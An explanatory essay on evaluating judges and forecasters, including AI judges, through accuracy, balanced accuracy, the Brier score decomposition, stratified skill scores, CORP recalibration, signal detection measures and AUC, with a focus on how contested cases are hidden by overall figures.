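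A majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, even after Jain and colleagues had repaired many missing or badly formatted verdicts. Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes, and AI judges often make the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between errors within juries of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. Mixing model families wasn't enough to make the errors independent.

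Jain and colleagues had more success with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

Their most accurate method leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the total. Human labels show how often a judge accepts valid and invalid outputs, which makes it possible to work back from the judge's approval rate to the true share of valid outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, and approves 94% of a new model's outputs. The estimated share of valid outputs is

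(0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.905.

Jain and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to all the judges and models together. With human labels for five models, they could estimate the share of valid feedback from the sixth to within about 1.2 percentage points. The largest error with the minority veto was 2.8 points.

The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. When the judge is weak, small errors in the approval rate also cause large errors in the estimate. In the example, an error of one point changes the estimate by almost five. The correction can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show a student which piece of feedback to ignore. The study covers a single task and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may well catch more mistakes.

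### What one validation figure leaves open

Researchers often justify using an AI judge by citing one overall figure for its agreement with people. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. Its judge, the model Qwen3-32B, marks each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. To validate the judge, the researchers asked at least two people to label each of 300 answers, 50 from each of six kinds of task. The judge matched the human labels on 92.67% of the answers.

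The judge accepted 190 of the 205 answers people considered correct and rejected 88 of the 95 they considered incorrect. Both rates are about 93%, so balanced accuracy is also about 93%, and the unequal class sizes don't explain the judge's high overall accuracy.

The judge's accuracy on contested answers is much less clear, because Zhao and colleagues don't divide the answers by difficulty or report how often the human annotators disagreed. The judge made 22 errors on the 300 answers. If 30 of the answers were contested, it could have got anywhere from 8 to all 30 of them right, depending on how many of its errors were on contested answers.

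All 300 answers also came from GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in their tests, while the judge has to grade much weaker systems as well. The memory systems that Zhao and colleagues compared scored between 12.3% and 57.2%. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers matters more when most answers are wrong. If it accepted 7 in 95 wrong answers from every system, as it did for GPT-5.2, the weakest system's true score would be about 6%, half its reported score, while the best system's would be about 58%, almost the same as reported. The systems would still rank in the same order. But weaker systems may make different kinds of mistakes, and a judge's error rate can depend heavily on the kind of mistake, as GPT-4's did on trivia.

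Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with four other AI judges, which agreed with it on 85% to 93% of the answers. This is somewhat reassuring, although the judges may share mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that AI judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people, mainly on subjective ratings. AMA-Bench asks factual questions, so the problem is probably smaller there.

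The answers on which the AI judges disagreed would be a good place to start looking for contested cases. Disagreement among the human annotators would also help, but it might not be enough. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of judges that rate summaries, warns that people and models may find different cases difficult. Some of the cases an AI judge finds hardest could therefore be ones that every annotator found easy.

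### When overall accuracy is the right measure

Overall accuracy is a good measure for choosing an evaluator if future cases will have the same mix as the test cases and every error does equal harm. Under those conditions, the most accurate evaluator will do the least damage. Evaluator A makes 59 errors per 1,000 cases and B makes 61. If those rates are right, an employer who loses the same amount from each error should hire A, however well B does on contested cases.

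The same reasoning applies to the judges of student feedback. With 900 valid and 100 invalid outputs, the typical judge makes 111 errors, while accepting every output produces only 100. If rejecting valid feedback is as bad as accepting invalid feedback, the developer would be better off without the judge.

The costs of different errors are rarely that equal. The computer scientist Foster Provost argued in 2000 that when one class is much rarer than the other, either the mix of classes or the costs of errors will almost certainly violate the assumptions behind accuracy. Finley made 95 errors, and a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have made 51. But Finley's forecasts were still worth having if warning people of one tornado was worth more than 2.6 false alarms (72 false alarms divided by 28 correct warnings), which seems likely because tornadoes can kill people.

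Small differences in how serious the errors are can change which evaluator is better. B becomes better than A once an error on a contested case is 8% worse than an error on an easy one. For the student feedback, let k be how many times worse it is to accept an invalid output than to reject a valid one. Of the three options in the table, accepting everything does the least harm if k is below about 1.4, the typical judge does the least between 1.4 and 3.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does the least above that. Balanced accuracy in effect sets k at 9, because valid outputs are nine times as common as invalid ones. That may be too high or too low, so a developer who has some idea of k should use that estimate instead.

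Errors on easy cases can also do more harm than errors on hard ones. Missing a tumour that any other radiologist would have seen, for example, may hurt patients more than missing a faint shadow. In that case, A's 99% accuracy on easy cases would be valuable.

Filtering changes the mix of cases. If a hospital uses software to clear the obvious scans, its radiologists will see mostly doubtful ones. A company may likewise let an AI judge handle routine outputs and send only the uncertain ones to a human overseer. If the company hired A as the overseer because of A's 94.1% overall accuracy, A would be right about half the time.

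## Calibration and resolution

A good overall Brier score can hide a forecaster's weak judgement on contested cases, just as high overall accuracy can hide it in evaluators who only answer yes or no. But the Brier score also splits exactly into parts that show why the score is good or bad.

Two of these parts measure calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, for example if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Resolution measures how much the outcome frequency after each forecast differs from the overall base rate. It is high if it nearly always rains after some forecasts and almost never after others.

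In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, proved that

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration, but the reliability term measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. For resolution, a higher value is better.

### Proving Murphy's identity

Murphy's own proof was long. A shorter one, in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), needs only school algebra.

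We first group the forecasts by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. For each group, let p be the stated probability, q the share of cases in which the event happened, and w the group's share of all forecasts. Let b be the overall base rate, which is the average of q across the groups, weighted by w.

Within a group, the average squared error is

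q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The same formula showed that the Brier score is proper, except that q was then the forecaster's belief and is now an observed frequency. Averaging over the groups, with Σ for a sum over all of them, gives

Brier score = Σw(p − q)² + Σwq(1 − q).

The first sum is the reliability term. To split the second, note that the variance of q, its average squared distance from b, is

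Σw(q − b)² = Σwq² − b².

It follows that Σwq(1 − q) = b − Σwq² = b(1 − b) − Σw(q − b)², and so

Brier score = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

These are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order.

### What each term measures

Uncertainty depends only on the cases. It equals the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time, and it is highest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time.

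Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the other two terms, reliability and resolution, by supposing that someone recalibrates the forecasts afterwards, replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Reliability is how much this improves the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate.

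A forecaster who always states the base rate has only one group of forecasts, in which p, q and b are all equal. Reliability is zero, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but resolution is also zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of how much this can worsen a score. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of a yes and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated and scores 0.25, while someone who can tell the two kinds of case apart scores 0.09. Checking calibration would not reveal this difference of 0.16.

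Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can't recover distinctions a forecaster never made. An employer with a long enough record can correct for someone who says 90% about events that happen 75% of the time, but no correction will help with someone who says 50% about everything.

Calibration still matters if nobody makes the correction. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes an invented forecaster who faces events with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, all equally common. He states each probability correctly, except that he says 100% when the true probability is 55%. His resolution is 0.029, but this error makes his reliability term 0.034. His Brier score is therefore 0.215, worse than the 0.21 he would have scored by always stating the base rate of 30%.

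The Brier skill score expresses this comparison as a single number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the reference scores 0. If the reference is the base rate, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The invented forecaster scores −0.02.

### A hundred forecasts

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, answers 100 questions. She finds 80 easy and says 50% on the other 20, which are contested.

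| Ana's forecast | Questions | Events | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 0.122 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, so her reliability term is zero. The base rate is 50%, which makes uncertainty 0.25. Her resolution is

0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.128,

and 0 − 0.128 + 0.25 gives the Brier score of 0.122. Her skill score is 0.51, about half of the way from the base rate to perfection. None of her resolution comes from the contested questions, on which she did no better than a coin.

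Her rival Ben gives the same answers on the easy questions, but on the contested ones he says 80% for ten, of which eight happen, and 20% for the other ten, of which two happen. His Brier score is 0.16 on the contested questions, compared with Ana's 0.25, and 0.104 overall, compared with her 0.122. The difference shrinks from 0.09 on the contested questions to 0.018 overall because only a fifth of the questions are contested.

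Ben, who leads on the Brier score, would do at least as well as Ana on any other proper score. Anyone with Ben's forecasts can reproduce Ana's by changing every 80% and 20% to 50%, but nobody can work out his forecasts from hers. Bröcker proved that when one set of forecasts can be derived from another in this way, the original set has at least as much resolution under any proper score. Because both forecasters are calibrated, any difference between their scores comes from resolution.

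Two forecasters who answer the same questions face the same uncertainty, so that term cancels when we compare them. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction-market prices, uses this to split an agent's lead over the market into two parts:

lead = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability).

Ben's lead over Ana is 0.018, all of it from resolution and none from calibration. If he had said 100% and 0% on the contested questions instead of 80% and 20%, his gain in resolution would have been the same, but overconfidence would have reduced his lead by 0.008, to 0.010. Overconfidence can likewise make an AI agent score worse than a market even when the agent has better information, because market prices are usually fairly well calibrated.

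### Resolution between and within strata

Much of Ana's and Ben's resolution comes from recognising easy questions. To separate this from skill on contested ones, we can sort the questions into strata, which are groups with similar difficulty or a similar level of agreement among raters. The strata here are 40 obvious noes, 40 obvious yeses and 20 contested questions.

The law of total variance says that the variance of a quantity across a whole population equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses it to derive Murphy's identity. Resolution is itself a variance, so we can apply the law again to split it:

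resolution = variance of the strata's base rates + average variance of q within strata.

Resolution between strata is what someone would achieve by knowing only each question's stratum and that stratum's base rate. Resolution within strata comes from the evaluator's own ability to distinguish questions that look alike to others.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Between strata | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Within strata | 0 | 0.018 |
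| Total resolution | 0.128 | 0.146 |

Ben's 0.018 is the variance of q on the contested questions (0.3² = 0.09) times their 20% share. His total resolution is only 14% higher than Ana's, but Ana has none within strata.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a general version of this split, in which each layer of information removes some of the remaining uncertainty. Someone who knows only the base rate scores 0.25. Knowing the strata lowers this to 0.122, and Ben's distinctions lower it to 0.104. A better-informed forecaster might lower it further, so the 0.104 doesn't measure how inherently unpredictable the events are.

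How resolution splits into a part between strata and a part within them depends on how we draw the strata. If we had used only two, "easy" and "contested", both would have had a base rate of 50%. Resolution between strata would have been zero, and we would have credited Ana with 0.128 of resolution within them, even though anyone could have told the obvious yeses from the obvious noes. A stratum should therefore contain only cases that an evaluator without special skill would treat alike.

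We also need to calculate q separately for each stratum. Suppose a forecaster says 70% in two strata of equal size, and the event happens 60% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled data, although the forecasts are too high in the first stratum and too low in the second.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, sorts questions by how uncertain the systems' average forecast is and, separately, by how much the systems disagree. Both methods use only the forecasts, because sorting cases by outcome can distort the scores. The first method puts obvious noes and obvious yeses in the same stratum, since average forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally certain. This does no harm when comparing systems on the same questions, but anyone who wanted to split resolution would have to separate the two kinds of question.

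### Two islands with unforecastable weather

Resolution between strata can make forecasters with no skill look skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Nobody can forecast the weather on either island beyond knowing its climate.

Suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% of days on the cool one. A forecaster puts the chance of this at 84% every day on the warm island and 16% every day on the cool one. The forecaster's Brier score on each island is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. Always forecasting the local base rate gives the same score, so the skill score on each island is zero.

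Pooling the two islands gives an overall base rate of 50%, which raises the reference score to 0.25 and the forecaster's skill score to about 0.46. All of the forecaster's resolution comes from distinguishing between the islands, not between cases on the same island.

Pooling the islands raises AUC too. On each island AUC is 0.5, because the forecaster gives the same forecast every day. If we draw one day above zero and one day below from the pooled data, there is a 71% chance that the warmer day came from the warm island and the colder day from the cool one, in which case the forecaster ranked them correctly. There is a 27% chance that both days came from the same island, in which case the forecasts tie and count as half a success. AUC is therefore about 0.84.

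Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island, using forecasts drawn at random from that island's climate. The further apart they moved the two climates, the more skilful the forecasts appeared. If the islands differ enough, nearly any forecast that matches each island's climate gets an almost perfect score, so it is hard to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

They found the same problem in real forecasts. Using data from 25 winters, they scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States with the equitable threat score, which gives credit for hits beyond those expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of places with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

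Pooling also gives some strata more weight than their share of the cases. In another simulation, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts worthless on one island and good on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both, the pooled threat score was 0.19, roughly halfway between the islands' separate scores. They then made the event happen on 26% of days on the island with good forecasts and 2% of days on the other. The pooled score rose to 0.50, close to the score of 0.53 for the island with good forecasts, even though each island still supplied half of the days.

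They mainly recommend calculating skill separately for each group of cases with a similar base rate. If someone needs a single number, they suggest averaging the groups' scores, weighted by the number of cases. Another option is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above each island's own median, although this may no longer answer the original question. They also recommend checking that forecasts which only state the local base rate score zero.

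Ana's skill score is zero in every stratum. Ben's is zero on the easy questions and 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 on the contested ones, for a weighted average of 0.07. Hamill and Juras also consider a single overall score in which the reference forecaster knows each stratum's base rate. Ben then gets 0.018/0.122 = 0.15. This is about twice the weighted average because the contested questions are a fifth of the total but account for 41% of the reference score. The 0.36 is more informative than either overall figure because it describes Ben's skill on the questions where he differs from Ana.

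Scoring groups separately makes the results less reliable. Each group contains fewer cases, so luck has more influence, and one unusual group can distort a weighted average. Estimating a group's base rate from its own few outcomes also gives the reference forecaster information that nobody could have had when forecasting, which makes the real forecaster seem less skilful by comparison.

The pooled score does measure how much better the forecasts are than those of someone who can't tell the islands apart. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever forecast people would use without the one under test, and that the overall base rate is often a poor choice. In his example, a computer model predicts average summer temperatures in Europe, which were rising over the period. The forecasts are evaluated with a score for temperatures that splits in the same way as the Brier score. The model's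 resolution is 0.079 °C against the long-run climate, but only 0.043 °C against a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

The choice of reference also affects how to read scores for AI forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate, which gives skill scores of 0.11 to 0.15. The reference was a single base rate for all nine question categories, which included sports, weather and politics. If yes answers were more common in some categories than in others, a model could have earned part of its skill score just by forecasting each category's base rate.

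Li and colleagues found that Brier scores differed far more between categories than between Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the largest difference between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009. The lower score on weather doesn't necessarily mean more skill, because the answers may have been more lopsided. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were given only the text of each question, so the results are a poor guide to current systems that can search for news.

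### Bins and small samples

Murphy's identity is exact when a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%. Many computer models can output any probability, so nearly every forecast may be different. Analysts usually sort such forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group.

With wide bins, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe examined forecasts of sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific and found that the terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true score when there were only a few bins. The difference comes from the variance of the forecasts within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues combine both with the resolution term, and the resulting term is less sensitive to bin width.

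This matters for contested cases because an analyst might well put every forecast from 20% to 80% in a single "unsure" bin. Ben's forecasts in that bin average 50%, and half of the events happen, so his resolution appears to be the same as Ana's, even though the two differ by 0.018.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If every forecast has its own bin, each q is either 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty. Any forecaster who never repeats a probability would then seem to have perfect resolution, with all the errors due to poor calibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that estimates from past data generally overstate how much recalibration could improve the score.

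Small groups cause similar errors even without bins. If a forecaster says 50% about ten coin tosses, heads will often come up four or six times, and the formula counts the difference as a calibration error. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that, on average, the usual formulas overestimate the reliability term, underestimate uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. They also prove that no method can remove the bias completely.

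Their correction reduces this bias. For a group of n forecasts, q(1 − q)/(n − 1) estimates how much luck has moved q. The correction subtracts the weighted average of these amounts from both reliability and resolution, then adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, where N is the total number of forecasts. Siegert tested this on his invented forecaster, using 100 simulated records of 250 forecasts each. The usual formula overestimated resolution by 0.0032 on average, or about 11%, while the corrected formula underestimated it by about 0.0003.

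The correction can also produce impossible results. For Ben's 20 contested forecasts, it lowers his resolution from 0.090 to a plausible 0.085, but it also lowers his reliability term from 0 to −0.018. That term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The negative value arises because his forecasts matched the observed frequencies more closely than even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could expect with so few cases.

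We also can't tell from the correction whether Ben was lucky. If he had picked at random which ten contested questions to put at 80%, there would have been about a 1% chance that his picks included at least eight of the ten events. His result is fairly strong evidence of skill if he was the one forecaster we chose in advance. But in a tournament with a hundred people who were all guessing, at least one would probably do as well.

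### Letting the data choose the bins

The number of bins can greatly change the results. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins. An analyst could therefore make a forecaster look better or worse calibrated by trying a few bin counts and choosing among them.

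Their alternative, CORP, removes that choice. It assumes that events should happen at least as often after higher forecasts as after lower ones, and it merges neighbouring forecasts only when the data violate this rule. Suppose a forecaster states 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% on five questions, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the 30% and 40% forecasts, so CORP merges them and gives both the average, 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which never decrease.

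The terms of the decomposition are differences between scores, as in Siegert's approach. The original forecasts score 0.172, the recalibrated ones 0.100 and the base rate 0.240. Miscalibration is 0.172 − 0.100 = 0.072, and resolution, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination, is 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140. Miscalibration minus resolution plus the base rate's score always equals the original score exactly, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative.

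Unlike Murphy's formula, CORP also accounts for the direction of the forecasts. Suppose Ben had got his contested questions backwards, so that eight of the ten events happened where he said 20% and two where he said 80%. Murphy's formula would still give him a resolution of 0.146 and would count the whole mistake as poor calibration. CORP would merge the two groups and give him a resolution of 0.128, the same as Ana's.

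In a later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. Uncertainty was 0.211 for all four sets.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
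| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecasts have the worst Brier score, but they separate flare days from quiet days nearly as well as the Belgian ones. Recalibrating all four sets would move Dublin clearly ahead of the Korean agency and almost level with Belgium. A buyer who could recalibrate the forecasts would rank them differently from one who had to use them as issued.

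CORP doesn't solve the problem of small samples. In the example with five questions, it turned a 60% forecast into certainty because of a single outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band to the plot that shows how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results would deviate by chance. The method also doesn't account for strata, so the forecaster on the two islands would still get credit for resolution that comes only from knowing the climate.

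### Mixed sets of questions

Weather forecasters answer the same question every day, so the base rate has a clear meaning. It is harder to interpret in a forecasting tournament, which may cover an election, a stock index and an epidemic. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, adapted Murphy's identity for tournaments with mixed topics, using data from a four-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

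The first difficulty is that questions stay open for different lengths of time. Competitors updated their forecasts every day, so a question that stayed open for a year would count far more than one that closed within a week. To prevent this, the organisers averaged the daily scores for each question and then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman show that Murphy's identity still holds if each daily forecast is weighted to match this averaging and the group frequencies use the same weights. An analyst could also give contested questions more weight.

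A harder problem is that resolution and the skill score depend on which outcome the question's wording counts as a yes. "Will the president leave office this year?" and "Will the president stay in office this year?" require the same forecast. Suppose that 100 questions all ask whether something will change, that ten of the changes happen, and that a forecaster says 10% every time. The Brier score is 0.09 and resolution is zero. If half the questions, including five of the ten where the change happens, are reworded to ask whether things will stay the same, the forecaster says 90% on those and 10% on the rest. The Brier score is still 0.09, but the base rate is now 50%, so resolution rises to 0.16 and the skill score rises from zero to 0.64.

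Merkle and Hartman deal with this by relabelling the answers at random many times and averaging the results. This stops arbitrary wording from deciding the outcome and treats all competitors alike. For yes-or-no questions, it also pushes the base rate towards 50%, so forecasters get credit for resolution for merely knowing that most things stay the same. The example of the two islands had the same problem. They also discuss coding each question by whether the status quo changed, which keeps a meaningful base rate but doesn't work for questions such as which range a stock index will fall in.

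They tried their method on four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions. The systems' scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than the Brier scores above. System 1 had the highest resolution (0.607) but the worst score (0.359), because its miscalibration was 0.198. System 2 had slightly less resolution (0.597) but much less miscalibration (0.149), which gave it the best score (0.321). If System 1's calibration errors are consistent enough to correct, it could be the better system to develop further.

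System 2 also had more resolution than System 3, with a 90% interval for the difference of 0.003 to 0.050. This interval reflects only the random relabelling. It leaves out chance in which questions the organisers asked, which could easily matter more with just 76 questions.

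## Discrimination and the threshold for saying yes

Many evaluators never state a probability. An umpire calls a ball or a strike, and a radiologist either reports pneumonia or doesn't. These verdicts depend partly on discrimination, the ability to tell yes cases from no cases, and partly on how much evidence the evaluator wants before saying yes. Accuracy depends on both, so a change in how much evidence an evaluator wants can be mistaken for a change in discrimination.

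### The ROC curve

We can turn probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts by choosing a threshold and counting every forecast at or above it as a yes. Here is what happens to Ben's 100 forecasts, which covered 50 events and 50 non-events:

| Threshold | Events called yes | Non-events called yes | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 72% | 8% |
| 80% | 44 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
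| 20% | 46 | 14 | 92% | 28% |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is a point on Ben's ROC curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. Lowering the threshold gives him more hits but also more false alarms. If we join the points with straight lines, starting from zero on both axes, the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.896. Guessing gives a diagonal line because its hit rate and false alarm rate are equal at every threshold.

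Ana said 50% on every contested question, so no threshold gives her Ben's combination of 88% hits and 12% false alarms. Her ROC curve otherwise has the same points as his, and her AUC is 0.884.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An evaluator who only says yes or no provides a single point on the curve. Signal detection theory estimates the rest of the curve by assuming that each case makes an impression of some strength, such as how guilty a defendant seems to a juror. The evaluator says yes when the impression is stronger than some threshold. Cases where the correct answer is yes make stronger impressions on average than cases where it is no, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces errors.

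In the simplest version, impressions from yes cases and from no cases both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

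To convert this to an AUC, imagine drawing one yes case and one no case. The difference between their impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the yes case makes the stronger impression with probability

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ reverses z. Here that is Φ(1.19), or 0.88.

The position of the threshold is

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2.

It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, negative for a lenient evaluator, who says yes readily, and positive for a strict one. These three invented evaluators all have a d′ of 1.68:

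| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c | Accuracy if 50% are yes cases | Accuracy if 10% are yes cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95.4% | 50.0% | −0.84 | 72.7% | 54.5% |
| Neutral | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Strict | 50.0% | 4.6% | 0.84 | 72.7% | 90.8% |

Balanced accuracy doesn't solve this problem. It equals the accuracy in the column for 50% yes cases, so it would rank the neutral evaluator above the other two. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which Peirce used to score Finley's forecasts, also depends on both sensitivity and the threshold.

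Confusing discrimination with the threshold for saying yes can lead an employer to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become more reluctant to report faults, not worse at seeing them, so measures meant to restore their sensitivity would fail.

A study of rectal cancer, *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature for the diagnosis*, shows how differently accuracy and d′ can describe the same people. Three radiologists judged whether 604 lymph nodes were malignant, with pathology results as the reference. The last two columns come from applying the formulas above to their results.

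| Radiologist | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 36.6% | 15.8% | 60.1% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Middle-grade | 55.2% | 28.5% | 63.2% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Senior | 39.2% | 5.0% | 66.7% | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The junior and middle-grade radiologists had almost equal discrimination (the ability to tell malignant nodes from benign ones), and differed mainly in how readily they called a node malignant. The senior radiologist was only 3.5 points more accurate than the middle-grade one and found fewer of the malignant nodes, but had about twice the discrimination.

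These values of d′ depend on the assumption that both groups of impressions have the same spread, which we can't test with a single pair of rates. If the assumption is wrong, d′ will change when an evaluator merely becomes stricter, and the comparison with the senior radiologist, who had the strictest threshold, may be misleading. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking evaluators to rate their confidence, which gives several points on the curve instead of one.

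### Leniency on contested cases

Changing the threshold changes verdicts only on cases whose impressions lie between the old and new thresholds, and most of these are contested. Suppose impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and average 3 for easy yes cases, 0.5 for contested yes cases, −0.5 for contested no cases and −3 for easy no cases. A neutral evaluator says yes above 0, and a lenient one above −1.

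| Share of cases right | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, half of them yes | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Contested cases, half of them yes | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Contested yes cases only | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Contested no cases only | 69.1% | 30.9% |

The two evaluators disagree on about 1% of easy cases and 31% of contested ones, although both have a d′ of 1 on the contested cases. Leniency lowers accuracy by one percentage point on easy cases and seven on contested ones.

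Leniency can also raise accuracy. If 80% of the contested cases were yes cases, the lenient evaluator's accuracy would be 80.8%, while the neutral one's would still be 69.1%. Reports of accuracy on contested cases should therefore also include either d′ or both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

Small sets of contested cases make d′ awkward to calculate. If an evaluator says yes to all ten yes cases, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a common fix is to add 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of yes cases and the number of no cases.

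### AUC on contested cases

Skill on contested cases shows up even less in AUC than in accuracy, because AUC compares pairs of one event and one non-event. Ben's 50 events and 50 non-events form 2,500 pairs, but both questions are contested in only 10 × 10 = 100 of them. On those 100 pairs Ben has an AUC of 0.80 and Ana has 0.50. They do equally well on the other 2,400, so the gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.012 overall. In general, if a share c of the cases is contested and the base rate is the same among them as among the rest, only c² of the pairs consist of two contested cases. That is 4% here, where 20% of the questions are contested.

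An evaluator can even rank every contested pair wrongly and still have a high AUC. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* gives an example with three groups, each containing one yes case and one no case:

| Group | Score of the no case | Score of the yes case | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the overall AUC is 0.89. The paper also shows that improving a group's AUC can lower the overall figure. If group B's no case scored 0.6 and its yes case 0.7, the group's AUC would rise from 0 to 1. But its no case would outrank the yes cases in A and C, so the overall AUC would fall to 7/9, or 0.78.

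The AUC within a stratum leaves out these comparisons between strata, which matter when all cases share one queue. A team that checks the highest-scoring outputs first would waste time on the no case in group B. Pooled AUC is more useful for that team, although it can also be high for someone who only knows each stratum's base rate, as on the two islands. The AUC within a small stratum is also unstable. If Ben had given 20% instead of 80% to one of the contested events, his AUC on contested questions would have been 0.75.

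Partial AUC is the area under one part of the ROC curve, usually the part with low false alarm rates. It suits a screening programme that must recall no more than, say, 8% of healthy people. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average hit rate there. For false alarm rates up to 8%, this is 36% for both Ana and Ben, so partial AUC over this range shows none of Ben's advantage. Between 8% and 28%, where the threshold passes through the contested questions, the average is 82% for Ana and 88% for Ben.

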